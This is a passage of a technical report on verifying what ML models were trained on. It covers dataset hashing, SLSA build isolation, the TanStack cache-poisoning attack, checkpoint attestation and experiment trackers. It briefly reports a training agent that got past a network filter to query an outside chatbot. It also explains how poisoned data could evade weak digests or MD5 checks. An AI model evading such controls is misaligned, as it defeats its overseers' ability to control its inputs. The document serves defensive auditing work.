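These commitments help only if the training job checks the data against them. VAMP can verify a dataset once before training or repeatedly during it. For repeated checks, it hashes minibatches, the small groups of examples that the model processes together. But engineers often choose the minibatch size by experiment, and VAMP needs a separate set of hashes for each size they might try.

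Gan and Ghodsi solve this problem in Sentry, a software library that checks data on the training chips themselves. It hashes each record separately and adds up the digests, using a method called lattice hashing. Each digest is treated as a row of 16-bit numbers, and the sum is taken position by position:

LtHash(M₁, …, Mₖ) = h(M₁) + … + h(Mₖ) mod 2¹⁶

The sum does not depend on the order of the records, so the job can shuffle and group them in any way. Sentry keeps one sum for each data provider. When the job has read all the data, it compares each sum with the one that provider signed. A provider that removes a record can subtract that record's digest instead of hashing the whole dataset again.

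The method has some weaknesses for large training runs. The comparison comes only after the job has read all the data, so the model may already have trained on an altered record. If the job skips or repeats part of the data, the sum will not match unless the developer adjusts it. The sum also stays the same if someone tampers with the order of the records, which C2PA warns can poison a model.

Sentry's digests may also be too short. An attacker who can add many chosen records can look for a combination that brings the sum to a desired value, so sums need to be longer than ordinary digests. Sentry uses 64 bytes, while Facebook engineers used 2,048 when they published this form of lattice hashing in 2019.

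Gan and Ghodsi measured Sentry on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card, using the CIFAR10 image dataset and the HellaSwag text dataset. The whole data pipeline ran up to 27 times faster for images and up to 10 times faster for text than a version that did the work on a CPU. In batches of 32, authentication took 13% of the pipeline's time for images and 5% for text, compared with 41% and 76% on the CPU. Going from one data provider to 128 made authentication 15% slower. Storing a digest and provider for every record added 6.5% to the size of the image dataset and 5% to the text dataset.

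These datasets are tiny (the CIFAR10 training images total about 150 megabytes), but the computation needed for hashing is unlikely to be the obstacle for language models. Training an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 48 billion arithmetic operations per token, while hashing the token's four bytes takes a few hundred.

### Deleted, confidential and generated data

Suppose a customer asks Larch to delete her conversation after Larch has signed the root. If Larch hashed whole shards, removing the conversation would make its shard fail every later check. If it hashed each conversation separately with its own random salt, it can erase her conversation and the salt and keep only the digest. The other conversations can still be checked against the root, and nobody can use the digest to test guesses about hers. The salts must be random because Larch could recompute an erased salt if it had derived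 them from one secret key.

Larch then signs a new root for the next version of the dataset, with a note of which entries it removed. The existing model's provenance still correctly refers to the old root, because deleting the conversation doesn't remove its influence on the weights. A dishonest developer could use deletion as an excuse to destroy evidence before an audit. If the developer has to log every deletion, an auditor would at least see a sudden rise in deletions, though not what the deleted records contained.

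A developer may have no right to show licensed data to anyone, but it can give each source its own branch of the tree. A newspaper that licensed its archive can then check its branch against its own files and learn almost nothing about the other sources. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can examine all the branches, but the public has to trust the auditor's report.

Sometimes a buyer only needs to know a property of the data, such as how much of it is in German. The developer can issue a distributional attestation, a signed statement of that property which refers to the data by its root. To check it, an auditor picks entries at random after the root is fixed, and the developer reveals them with inclusion proofs. A sample of 1,000 documents gives the German share to within about three percentage points, with 95% confidence. To estimate the share of tokens rather than documents,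 the auditor should sample packed sequences. C2PA suggests a similar use of statistics to show that a developer didn't cherry-pick its test data.

Sampling often misses rare content. If one document in 10,000 is malicious, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no malicious documents about 90% of the time, and an auditor would need to sample about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Cryptographic methods can compute a property of the dataset without revealing any documents to the auditor, but they require much more computation.

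Synthetic data, which another model generates, can be hashed like any other text, but its origin is harder to establish. The manifest should include the generating model's digest, the prompts and the sampling settings, though running the same model again may give different text. A developer that used a commercial model over the internet probably has no digest for the model and no way to run that version later. The developer should therefore save the generated text and treat its stated origin as a claim that others may be unable to check.

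In reinforcement learning, much of the data doesn't exist when training starts, because the model writes its answers during the run. The developer can commit in advance to the tasks, the scoring code and any scoring model, but has to commit to the answers as they appear. In a run of 1,024 steps with 1,024 answers each, the platform could build a small tree over each step's answers and scores and log the root before updating the weights. Each log entry would include the digest of the previous one, so nobody could later insert or remove a step unnoticed. The roots for the whole run of about a million answers take up only 32 kilobytes. They fix what the answers were, but don't prove that the model wrote them. If the model searched the web or used other tools, the platform must also save the results, since the same search may return different results later.

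### Public records of what a model was trained on

Most developers are not yet debating proofs because they lack a basic description of their data. Nierbeck and Goodyear (2026), in *Tiny model, full provenance*, cite a 2024 audit that found licences missing for more than 70% of datasets on popular hosting sites. They work on Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project for publishing dataset descriptions in a common format. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026), Sourcelume adds signing and a registry to existing standards for describing datasets.

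Sourcelume has two kinds of record. A dataset record gives the data's origin, its licence and the chain of people or organisations that have held it. The project has tried this format on Mímir, a public training corpus from Danish Foundation Models. The model's producer publishes a training record, which links to the dataset records and gives each dataset's token count and share of the total. These shares show how heavily the run relied on each source, which a list of file digests doesn't show.

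The training record also has a disclosure field, which the producer sets to "complete", "partial" or "undisclosed". This fills the gap that SLSA left when it dropped its own completeness field. A bank could reject any model whose record isn't marked "complete", so a producer that omitted a dataset would have to lie explicitly to get its model accepted. But Nierbeck and Goodyear say that Sourcelume doesn't determine whether licensing claims are true. The "complete" label likewise depends on the producer's honesty. Records are linked by stable identifiers, which identify the exact data only if the records also contain digests.

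Publishing the data would remove much of the need for trust. OpenWALDO, a project that Rocky Linux founder Gregory Kurtzer launched in August 2026, aims to build a shared public corpus with a bill of materials that connects sources and licences to training runs and released models. Anyone could download such a corpus, hash it and compare the root. The launch announcement, *Rocky Linux founder Gregory Kurtzer builds OpenWALDO* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), also invites companies to add proprietary data. Outsiders could check the public part of the data for a model trained on both, but would still need the company or an auditor to account for the rest.

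## Isolated build platforms and long-running training jobs

When a cloud platform attests that it loaded Larch's committed dataset, the bank relies on that platform to record the job truthfully and to stop anyone else from interfering with it. SLSA's Build level 3 sets rules for both, but they were written for software builds and are much harder to apply to a training run that lasts two months and crashes every day or so.

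### What level 3 asks of a platform

At level 3, SLSA requires the platform to isolate each job, even from other jobs in the same project. Five rules define this isolation, and each applies fairly directly to a training cluster.

| Rule | On a training cluster |
|---|---|
| A job can't reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance | The signing key stays off the machines that run training code |
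| Jobs that overlap in time can't influence each other | Two jobs on one machine can't change each other's memory |
| A job can't affect the environment of a later job | Each job starts in a fresh container, with nothing left over on the local disk |
| A job can't put false entries in a cache that another job uses | Nobody's test job can replace the base model that a colleague's job will load |
| The platform offers no way to influence a job remotely unless the provenance lists every interaction as an external parameter | Engineers can't log in to a running job unless the platform records everything they do |

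The cache rule is awkward for training teams, who share caches to avoid spending hours re-tokenizing a corpus or re-downloading a 140-gigabyte base model for every job. SLSA requires a build's output to be the same with or without the cache, but two training runs rarely match anyway, so comparing outputs would prove little. A platform can instead check each cached file against its expected digest before a job loads it.

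An isolated job can still fetch undeclared data, as Larch's script did, so it is not necessarily hermetic. *Requirements*, a page from the first draft of SLSA, put isolation and fresh environments at level 3 and hermetic builds at level 4. A hermetic build had to declare every step, source and dependency in advance by an immutable reference, such as a digest, and run without network access. Level 4 also banned user parameters, apart from the choice of source and starting script, and allowed remote access to the platform only if it was rare, logged and approved by several people.

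SLSA deferred the hermetic build requirement when it released version 1.0 because the requirement was likely to change in ways that would break existing implementations, and the project preferred to publish a small, stable standard soon. The version 1.2 specification also says that hermetic builds would need substantial changes to both the platform and each build.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries. Its release workflow ran on GitHub Actions and published to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. In May 2026, attackers released malicious versions through this workflow without first stealing anyone's credentials. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes three steps:

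1. On 10 May, the attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code from their own copy of the repository. This triggered a workflow that ran their code with access to the main project's cache.
2. Their code saved 1.1 gigabytes of altered packages in the cache, under the name that the release workflow would later look up. They could work out this name in advance from a public file. The packages sat there for eight hours.
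3. On 11 May, a maintainer merged an unrelated change, which started the release workflow. It loaded the altered packages, and these searched the memory of the process running the job for the token that proves the workflow's identity. They then used the token to publish directly to npm.

The attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, according to OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). The malware stole credentials from the machines that installed it and used them to publish altered versions of other packages the victims maintained. Unit 42 counted 169 affected npm packages by the end of the day.

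These included the client libraries that programmers use to call Mistral AI's models. Mistral (2026) found that the attack had involved a developer's device but had not affected the company's infrastructure. Mistral's altered npm packages did not work because they referred to a missing file. The altered Python package worked on Linux, where it began stealing credentials as soon as a program imported it. A training script might import such a library to have another company's model score answers, so an attack like this could reach a training job.

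SLSA's response to the attack lists three isolation rules that GitHub's platform did not enforce. One job poisoned a cache that another job used, the release job could reach the identity that signed its provenance, and the attackers' code carried over from one job into a later job's environment.

Early reports drew a harsher conclusion. Unit 42 called this the first documented worm to publish malicious npm packages with valid Build level 3 provenance. VentureBeat reported that all 84 versions carried it, and that the security company Socket's automated scanner flagged every version within six minutes, while provenance checks flagged none. If the reported level was correct, the attackers had defeated SLSA's highest build level.

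SLSA replies that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, which doesn't require a platform to separate caches or keep the signing identity away from the job. SLSA argues that a real level 3 platform would have prevented this attack by blocking the cache poisoning.

SLSA is right that the builds did not meet level 3, since the written rules for that level forbid what the attackers did. But the builds are easy to mistake for level 3, because the attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and GitHub's hosted machines, and SLSA provenance has no field for the level. A consumer has to look up the builder's level in its own list, as the bank did, and one wrong entry there makes it treat a level 2 build as level 3.

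The reports are right that, as with Ultralytics, accurate provenance didn't make the packages safe. SLSA concedes this, and also that the unsafe workflow that let the attackers in is outside its scope. Unit 42 describes a simpler attack three weeks later, on 1 June. Someone used a Red Hat employee's compromised GitHub account to add unreviewed code, and Red Hat's own workflows released at least 32 malicious packages with valid provenance. Stricter isolation would not have helped, because the attacker didn't need to interfere with another job. Consumers would have needed evidence that somebody had reviewed the source code.

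As a fix, VentureBeat recommends that only a separate publishing job be able to request the token, and that this job not load a shared cache. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, told VentureBeat that the important flaw was instead npm's trust in the whole repository, when it should have trusted one workflow on one branch. VentureBeat's analysis is more convincing, because the attackers' code was already running inside the correct workflow and would have passed that narrower check too. In training, too, the software that signs the record should run separately from the training code.

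Outside researchers noticed the attack on TanStack within about 20 minutes. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), TanStack acknowledged that the attack could have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malware hadn't broken the project's tests. Both release jobs failed but still published packages, and SLSA suggests setting an alarm for that combination. A training platform couldn't use the same alarm, because a training job has usually saved some good checkpoints before it crashes.

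### Crashes and changes during training

The best public evidence about long training runs comes from teams that published their logs. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) describes how Meta trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 992 chips. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones, or about one restart every 14 hours in total.

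Other teams had similar problems. *BLOOM* (2022) reports an average of one or two chip failures a week during training of a multilingual model of about the same size. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run on 480 chips that had hardware trouble almost every week. A single failed chip stopped the whole job, so the team swapped in a spare machine and relaunched from the latest checkpoint. The 7-billion-parameter model in the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) took 49 days to train, and somebody had to submit a new job by hand after every interruption.

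Restarting with the same settings should make little difference to the model, but engineers often change something when they restart. When the loss (the measure of prediction error) rose sharply during Meta's run, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. Early in the run, they also lowered the cap on gradients, which limits how strongly one batch of data can change the weights, from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried a different optimizer, switched back, and moved to a newer version of Megatron, a library for training large models. The final weights therefore came from more than one version of the software and from a learning-rate schedule that nobody had written down at the start.

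The data can also change during training. The BLOOM team added 25 billion tokens of repeated text after other researchers published new estimates, mid-run, of how much data a model of a given size needs. A data manifest signed before the run would still have covered that text, but not how often the model saw it. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases, with an updated data mix in the second. If a new mix includes new documents, the developer has to sign a new root.

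Software makes some of these decisions. In the training run for an earlier model from the same group, *K2-V2* (2025), the job automatically returned to an earlier checkpoint when a loss spike lasted too long. The code commit covers this rule but doesn't show how often it was triggered or which stretches of training the job discarded.

### Notebooks, package installs and tools

Small teams often train from a notebook, a document where an engineer runs code in pieces while the program stays in memory. The engineer can run the pieces in any order, or edit and rerun them, so the saved notebook may not match what was run. Under the rule on remote influence, a level 3 platform would have to record every command as an external parameter. That is technically possible, but the bank could hardly compare several hundred typed commands with what it expected. It is more practical to use notebooks for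 experiments and train the released model from a fixed script.

Many training scripts install software packages when they start. If a script doesn't specify exact versions, each restart can install different ones. A job that restarted 105 times would download its packages from the public registry 106 times. Any of those downloads could fall within the few hours when a malicious version is available, as with Mistral's package. Building the container image once, before the run, and reusing it after every restart avoids this problem.

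Reinforcement learning is harder to contain. In K2-Horizon's post-training, the model acted in a sandbox, used a search engine or talked to a simulated user, and a program scored the outcome. Search results affect the scores and therefore the weights, but no one can list the results in advance. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that on 20 September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The chatbot thus became an undeclared input to training. SLSA's isolation rules would not have prevented the query, because the job itself made it.

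A developer can get closer to a hermetic run by replacing the live web with a saved copy that has its own digest. If the model needs live results, the control plane can send all outside traffic through a proxy that records each request and reply. The platform has to block every other outside connection to keep that record complete.

### Attesting a run in segments

To capture this history, the platform can divide the run into segments, each from one checkpoint to the next, and issue a provenance statement for each segment. It would work like this:

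1. The scheduler, which is part of the control plane, starts the job in fresh containers. It supplies the code commit, the container image, the settings, the root of the data manifest, the range of training sequences to use and the digest of the starting checkpoint.
2. The job trains and saves a new checkpoint. This has to include the state of the optimizer, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data as well as the weights, because all of them affect what happens next.
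3. The scheduler signs a statement that has the new checkpoint as its subject and the old one among its dependencies. The signing key never leaves the scheduler.
4. The next segment starts from the new checkpoint, after the platform has checked its digest.

A checkpoint carries influence from one job to the next without breaking the rule on later environments, because the new job specifies that exact checkpoint by digest. The job doesn't have to stop at every checkpoint. The scheduler can sign a statement while training continues, and create new containers only after a failure or a change of settings.

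To change a setting, an engineer sends the scheduler a signed request with the old value, the new value and the reason. The scheduler checks that the engineer is allowed to make the change, ends the segment at a checkpoint, signs a record of the event and starts the next segment with the new value as an external parameter. If the loss has diverged, the scheduler can start the next segment from an older checkpoint.

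Researchers have already built parts of this. *Interactive Training* (2025) presents software that lets people or AI agents adjust a run in progress and logs every intervention so it can be replayed. If the training job writes such a log itself, whoever controls the job can edit it, so level 3 would require intervention requests to go through the scheduler first. *AutoRL* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that manage reinforcement learning runs. The system timestamps each intervention and records the parent run and checkpoint of every resumed run. Neither system needs signatures for its own purpose, but a provenance platform could sign the same information.

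Suppose Larch trains a model of its own, and the platform records these segments:

| Segment | Starts from | Ends at | Event before the segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | New weights | Step 20,000 | None |
| B | End of A | Step 40,000 | The scheduler replaced a failed machine |
| C | End of B | Step 60,000 | None |
| D | End of B | Step 60,000 | The loss diverged in C, so an engineer went back and halved the learning rate |
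| E | End of D | Step 80,000 | Two engineers approved a new data mix |

There are now two checkpoints for step 60,000, so a step number isn't enough to identify one. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on training a 120-billion-parameter model, describes an overlap that happened by accident. An error while saving corrupted the checkpoint at step 3,009, and the next run resumed from step 2,909. Digests distinguish such checkpoints, so a verifier can start with the released checkpoint and follow the digests back through E, D, B and A to the initial weights. Segment C did not contribute to the model, but Larch should keep its record because an auditor may want to know how many attempts Larch made and what it discarded.

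Ending each segment at a checkpoint also deals with crashes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that 23 interrupted runs on a 504-chip cluster lost an average of 0.98 hours of training each. The lost work happened after the last checkpoint, so it never affected the final weights and the provenance can leave it out.

The storage and computing overhead looks manageable. In the first phase of training on that cluster, the job saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours, which would give about 650 in a two-month run. At three kilobytes per statement, the whole record would take up about 2 megabytes. A full checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model, at roughly 14 bytes per parameter, is about a terabyte. At the hashing speed Gan and Ghodsi measured, 100 processes could hash it in half a minute.

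### How far the segments can be trusted

Each segment can reach Build level 3 if the platform follows all five isolation rules and the control plane writes or verifies the statement. SLSA sets no limit on how long a job may run, and it treats all the machines in a distributed job as one build environment. The main obstacle is probably cultural, because engineers would have to give up the direct access to running jobs that they use to diagnose the kinds of failure described above.

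SLSA rates each build separately, so the run as a whole has no level. If Larch had trained segment B on an engineer's workstation, segment E could still have level 3 provenance. The bank therefore needs to check every segment, or rely on a verification summary from someone who has.

Level 3 also has a loophole that matters for training. The isolation rules allow a job to call a remote service outside the platform. Larch could submit a ten-line script that sends all the work to another cluster and downloads the finished checkpoint. The provenance would correctly describe the script, but the list of dependencies might omit the other cluster.

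A hermetic platform would close this loophole and also block undeclared datasets. Training on thousands of chips needs a network because the chips constantly exchange results, so "hermetic" would have to mean that the job can reach only its own machines and the declared data. Pretraining could work this way, since its data exists before the job starts.

The people who run the platform are another weakness. Trusting them is reasonable when Larch rents machines from an independent cloud provider. But a developer that owns its cluster also controls the scheduler and the signing key, so it could forge the whole chain of segment records, even though those records can expose a careless or rogue engineer. Repeating the training would rarely show whether the records are genuine, so an outsider would need either an assessor with access to the control plane or chips that isolate the job from the machine's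 owner.

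## Experiment trackers and metadata stores as training records

Few training teams have a scheduler that signs a record of every segment of a run. For most, the only record of a run is in an experiment tracker, a program that stores settings, results and files so that engineers can compare runs. Trackers already hold much of what a provenance statement needs, but they are built for colleagues who trust each other and usually let the training team write and change almost anything.

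### Runs, artifacts and the events that link them

MLflow, a widely used open-source tracker, groups runs into experiments. A run is one execution of a training script. It has parameters, which the script logs once (such as the learning rate), and metrics, which are series of values (such as the loss at each step). It also has tags, which are labels users can change, and artifacts, which are files the script saves with the run.

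Weights & Biases, a commercial tracker, has similar runs but gives artifacts their own entries. Each artifact is a versioned set of files, and a script declares which versions it used and which it produced. The tracker can then draw a graph linking a dataset to a model through one or more runs.

ML Metadata, a Google library that Kubeflow has used to record machine-learning pipelines, stores this graph directly as artifacts, executions and events. Each event links one execution to one artifact as an input or an output. Larch's fine-tuning job would be one execution with two input events, for the base model and the support conversations, and one output event for the new model. To trace the model, someone finds the execution that produced it, then does the same for each input. In-toto's link files allow the same search, but in-toto matches files by digest, whereas ML Metadata follows database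 IDs.

### Larch's fine-tuning run in a tracker

Suppose Larch's training script logs to MLflow. When the run starts, MLflow saves the time, the user's name, the script's name and, if the script is in a Git repository, the current commit. If Larch turns on autologging, MLflow also collects hyperparameters and losses from the training frameworks it supports. *Gypscie* (2026) describes a system that manages models and datasets across platforms and uses autologging to collect metrics after every epoch (a pass through the training data).

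Weights & Biases saves more than MLflow by default, including the command line, the installed packages, the load on the chips and uncommitted code changes. If an engineer edits the script and starts training without committing the edit, MLflow shows the previous commit, which is not the code that ran.

Everything else, including the dataset, the base model and the checkpoints, appears in the record only if somebody added code to the script to log it. *yProv4ML* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) reports that MLflow's model registry does not trace models from other sources, so users have to invent a tag for a model's origin. Larch's base model came from another company, so its recorded origin would be whatever text a Larch engineer typed.

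Some facts are likely to be missing altogether. MLflow would not detect the 50,000 extra conversations that Larch's script downloaded. According to *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026), MLflow, Weights & Biases and similar tools are also not built to record preprocessing steps, so the filtering of the conversations may go unrecorded. Restarts also split the record, because each one creates a new run unless the script supplies the old run's identifier. A job like Meta's, with more than a hundred restarts, could appear as more than a hundred separate entries.

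### Trackers against the requirements for provenance

These omissions can happen in an honest team, but a team could also fabricate an entire run, because MLflow accepts whatever a script sends, including timestamps. A short script could create a run dated last month, with a smoothly falling loss curve, without training anything.

The table compares how the three tools behave by default.

| | MLflow | Weights & Biases | ML Metadata in Kubeflow |
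|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the record? | The training script | The training script | Pipeline software, partly from inside the job's container |
| Can the job alter it? | Yes, with the access it uses for logging | Yes, with its access key | Yes, if it can reach the metadata service |
| Does it identify artifacts by digest? | Not files; tabular datasets get a short, partial digest | Yes, with MD5 | Only if the pipeline adds a digest |
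| Can people edit or delete records? | Users can change tags and delete runs | Users can edit settings and delete runs | Clients can update entries, and database administrators can delete them |
| Is anything signed? | No | No | No |

MLflow's default digest for a tabular dataset is weak evidence that the data hasn't changed. It is eight characters long and covers at most the first 10,000 rows, so if someone replaced row 10,001 with a poisoned conversation, the digest would stay the same. It also has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so an attacker could keep making small changes to a poisoned dataset until its digest matched the original's.

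Weights & Biases hashes whole files with MD5, an older function for which researchers can construct two different files with the same digest. An outside attacker still can't make a malicious file that matches an existing one. But a dishonest developer could prepare a harmless dataset and a poisoned one together so that they share a digest, then train on the poisoned dataset and show the auditor the harmless one.

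An ordinary tracker record would reach SLSA Build level 1 at best. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a proposal for attested machine-learning pipelines, similarly notes that Weights & Biases, Kubeflow Pipelines and the tracker Neptune typically provide only unauthenticated metadata, which makes them less suitable for establishing trust in a pipeline.

A tracker hosted by an outside company gives somewhat better evidence, because the training team doesn't control the server. Weights & Biases normally receives entries while the job is running, so its logs could show roughly when each one arrived. But it also accepts runs that a team recorded offline and uploaded later. For those, the arrival time shows only that the record existed by then.

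### Exporting tracker records in standard formats

Most trackers store records in their own formats, which makes it hard to combine records from different tools. Several research projects convert them to PROV, a provenance standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). PROV describes entities (such as files), the activities that use or generate them, and the agents responsible. Conversion standardises how a record is described but does not make it more trustworthy than the tracker it came from.

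MLflow2PROV, which Schlegel and Sattler presented in 2023, builds a PROV graph after training by merging the histories from a project's Git repository and MLflow server. According to the documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *mlflow2prov*, users must patch MLflow before the tool can read deleted model versions. Without the patches, the graph would omit those deletions, which an auditor would particularly want to see. The project also appears dormant, since Ecosyste.ms dates its last code update to more than two years ago.

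Padovani and colleagues describe yProv4ML, a library that instead creates a PROV file during the run. It saves environment variables and required libraries automatically, while the script logs parameters, metrics and files through functions much like MLflow's. Environment variables often contain passwords and access keys, so Larch would have to remove those before showing the file to the bank. The library writes the final file only when the script signals the end of the run, so a crash could leave the record unfinished.

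To measure the overhead, Padovani and colleagues trained a small handwritten-digit classifier without provenance, with the default records, and with added system metrics such as memory and chip use. The run with system metrics took the longest, but memory use barely changed. The test is harsh because training steps on such a small model are so short that logging takes up a large share of the time. The team has also used the library on up to 512 GPUs at once on Frontier, a US supercomputer, but still lists lower overhead as future work.

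Storage is easier to reduce. In *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025), one plain-text provenance file was 39.82 megabytes. Moving the metrics into a separate file in a compact numerical format cut the total by over 93%, to 2.74 megabytes with one format and 2.35 with another. That is still hundreds of times larger than a typical SLSA statement, but tiny compared with a checkpoint.

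OpenLineage, an open standard for reporting what data jobs do, covers some of the preprocessing that trackers miss. A data job sends events when it starts and finishes, with the names of the datasets it read and wrote. Plugins can send these events from common data-processing systems without changes to each job's code. If Larch filtered its conversations in such a system, the events would link the filtered dataset to the original. But the standard identifies datasets by name, so Larch would need to add digests to show exactly which version the job read.

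### How complete tracked metadata is

There is little evidence on how much of this information teams record in practice. For a thesis at the Vienna University of Technology, *Building Bridges in Research* (2025), Dass built a recording framework around MLflow and tested it on nine small notebook runs. Of the 269 terms Dass compiled from five standard vocabularies for describing data and experiments, 150 (56%) appeared as field names in the framework's output. When Dass excluded terms irrelevant to the task, such as those about deployment, the same 150 made up 70% of the remaining 214.

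The framework matched every term in a vocabulary designed for machine-learning models, but only 41% of the relevant terms in PROV. The unmatched terms in the full list included the field for a dataset's MD5 digest, which would have helped identify the exact data.

These figures probably overstate what an ordinary team records, because Dass built the framework to capture provenance and some fields needed manual entry. The test also checked only whether a field was present, so a wrong dataset name would score as well as a correct one.

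### What trackers offer an investigator

Despite these gaps, trackers are worth keeping because they contain details that a provenance statement leaves out. Suppose the bank finds that Larch's model sometimes repeats a real customer's phone number. The provenance statement identifies the code and the data manifest. The tracker might show that the training loss fell sharply partway through the run while the loss on held-out conversations rose, which suggests that the model had begun to memorise its training data. An investigator could use checkpoints from before and after that point to decide where to look next.

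The tracker may also contain runs that Larch abandoned. If five earlier runs had the same problem, Larch probably knew about it before the release. A provenance statement for the released model would not include those runs.

Padovani and colleagues write that provenance remains uncommon in machine learning because collecting it can slow the job down, adding it to a project takes work, and developers see little immediate benefit. Trackers have largely overcome the last two problems because many teams already run one, and engineers use it every day to decide which experiment to try next. They will therefore notice a missing loss curve much sooner than a missing entry in an attestation they don't read.

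### Turning a tracker record into signed evidence

Larch could keep its tracker and strengthen the record in three steps:

1. **Identify every important file by digest.** The script logs the data manifest's root and the base checkpoint's SHA-256 digest as parameters, which MLflow doesn't normally let users overwrite. It also logs a digest for each checkpoint as it saves it.
2. **Chain the log entries.** The script hashes each new entry together with the digest of the chain so far, and regularly sends the latest digest to a service that Larch doesn't control.
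3. **Move the final record out of the job's reach.** When the run ends, the control plane exports the tracker's record, hashes it and signs a provenance statement that refers to it.

If eᵢ is the i-th log entry and H is the hash function, the chain's digest after that entry is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where ‖ means that one string of bytes follows the other. The training team could edit an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain in seconds, but the new digests would not match the outside copies. Larch's run lasted 9 hours and 44 minutes, so sending a digest every ten minutes would produce 58 of them, which take up less than 2 kilobytes. Larch could then rewrite at most the last ten minutes of its log without detection. It could still log false values from the beginning, but it would have to invent them before knowing how the run would turn out.

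In the signed statement, the control plane should separate what it observed from what the job reported. The main provenance fields can hold facts it observed directly, such as which container it started, which commit it supplied and how long the chips were in use. The tracker's export belongs among the byproducts, identified by its digest. The signature then shows that the job reported a certain loss curve, but not that the curve is accurate. Copying the tracker's list of datasets into the resolved dependencies would break SLSA's level 3 rule unless the platform verified each entry.

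The platform can compile its own list of datasets by monitoring the storage system. Ormenisan, Meister and colleagues, at KTH Royal Institute of Technology and the company Logical Clocks, replace logging code in the training script with change records from the file system and other parts of the platform. If a platform also logged every file a job read, it could detect a script that used an undeclared dataset from the company's own storage. It would still not detect the conversations that Larch's script downloaded from an outside server.

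An auditor can compare the experiment tracker's record with the scheduler's. If the tracker lists ten hours of training on 16 chips but the scheduler shows the chips were in use for only two, the tracker's record is false. A careful forger could pass this check by training on undeclared data for the full ten hours while logging the loss curve from a different run.

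## Tracing a model through post-training, quantization and format conversion

The signed statement for Larch's fine-tuning run covers one checkpoint, which the bank may never load. Its 16 gigabytes of weights are too much for ordinary laptops. If the bank wants to run the model on laptops, Larch trains it a little more, quantizes it to about 5 gigabytes and saves it in another format. Each step rewrites the bytes, so the final file's digest isn't in the original statement.

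### Linking each step to the one before

Larch can connect the final file to the training run by issuing an attestation for every step and linking the steps by digest, as a platform does with the segments of a long run. Each attestation also contains the digest of the input's own attestation. If Aᵢ is the attestation for step i, dᵢ is the digest of its output and H is the hash function, then

Aᵢ = signed record of (dᵢ₋₁, H(Aᵢ₋₁), code and settings, dᵢ)

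The file digest identifies the previous file, but one file can have several attestations. Larch could later sign a second statement that omits an embarrassing dataset for the same checkpoint, and the file digest would match both. Including the attestation digest, H(Aᵢ₋₁), shows which statement the next step relied on, so the newest attestation identifies every earlier one in the chain. If Larch corrects an early statement, however, it has to reissue all the later ones or publish the correction separately.

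Here is the chain for the bank's file:

| Step | Input | Output | What the attestation adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, by the base model's developer | Web text and other data | Base model, 19ae77... | Data manifest, code |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Base model | Fine-tuned model, 4be19c... | Support conversations, settings |
| Preference training | Fine-tuned model | Adapter, 90d3f2... | Pairs of answers with the better one marked |
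| Adapter merge | Fine-tuned model and adapter | Merged model, 6a71bb... | Scaling factor, number format |
| Format conversion | Merged model | 16-bit GGUF file, c20e58... | Converter version |
| Quantization | 16-bit GGUF file | 4-bit GGUF file, f58a04... | Quantizer build, recipe, calibration file |

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. With llama.cpp, conversion comes before quantization because the quantizer works on GGUF files.

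The chain branches at the merge. Larch did its preference training with a LoRA adapter, which consists of two thin matrices, U and V, for each weight matrix W. The merge calculates

W′ = W + sUV

where s is a fixed scaling factor. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and an adapter of rank 16 (the short side of U and V), the adapter has 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The merge attestation has to list both the fine-tuned model and the adapter, each with its own attestation.

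The bank starts with the quantization attestation for the file it downloaded and follows the links back to the base model, checking each attestation.

### What a missing link hides

Suppose Larch never signed an attestation for the merge. The bank can still see that someone converted and quantized a model with the digest 6a71bb, and that Larch trained a fine-tuned model and an adapter. But no attestation connects 6a71bb to the model and adapter Larch trained. An employee could have replaced the merged model with a different 8-billion-parameter model, and every remaining signature would still be valid.

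If Larch gives the bank the fine-tuned model and the adapter, the bank can close this gap by doing the merge itself and comparing digests. Without the adapter, it could subtract the fine-tuned weights from the merged ones. If Larch merged a rank-16 adapter, the difference for each matrix will have rank 16 or less, apart from rounding. That would be decent evidence of a merge, though it wouldn't show what data the adapter was trained on.

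A missing fine-tuning attestation is worse. The bank would have digests of the model before and after fine-tuning but no record of the data or code used, and it couldn't fill the gap by recomputing the step. The pretraining attestation is usually missing today. The bank then knows exactly which base model Larch used, which helps if someone later finds a backdoor in it, but knows nothing about how that model was trained.

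### Atlas, a system for building chains automatically

Spoczynski and colleagues designed Atlas at Intel Labs to produce these chains without relying on engineers to write them. They assume that the developer, the cloud provider and the model hub might each cheat. The provider runs a program called the attestation client alongside each job, and the process has four parts:

1. **Artifact measurement.** The client hashes every file that enters or leaves the job.
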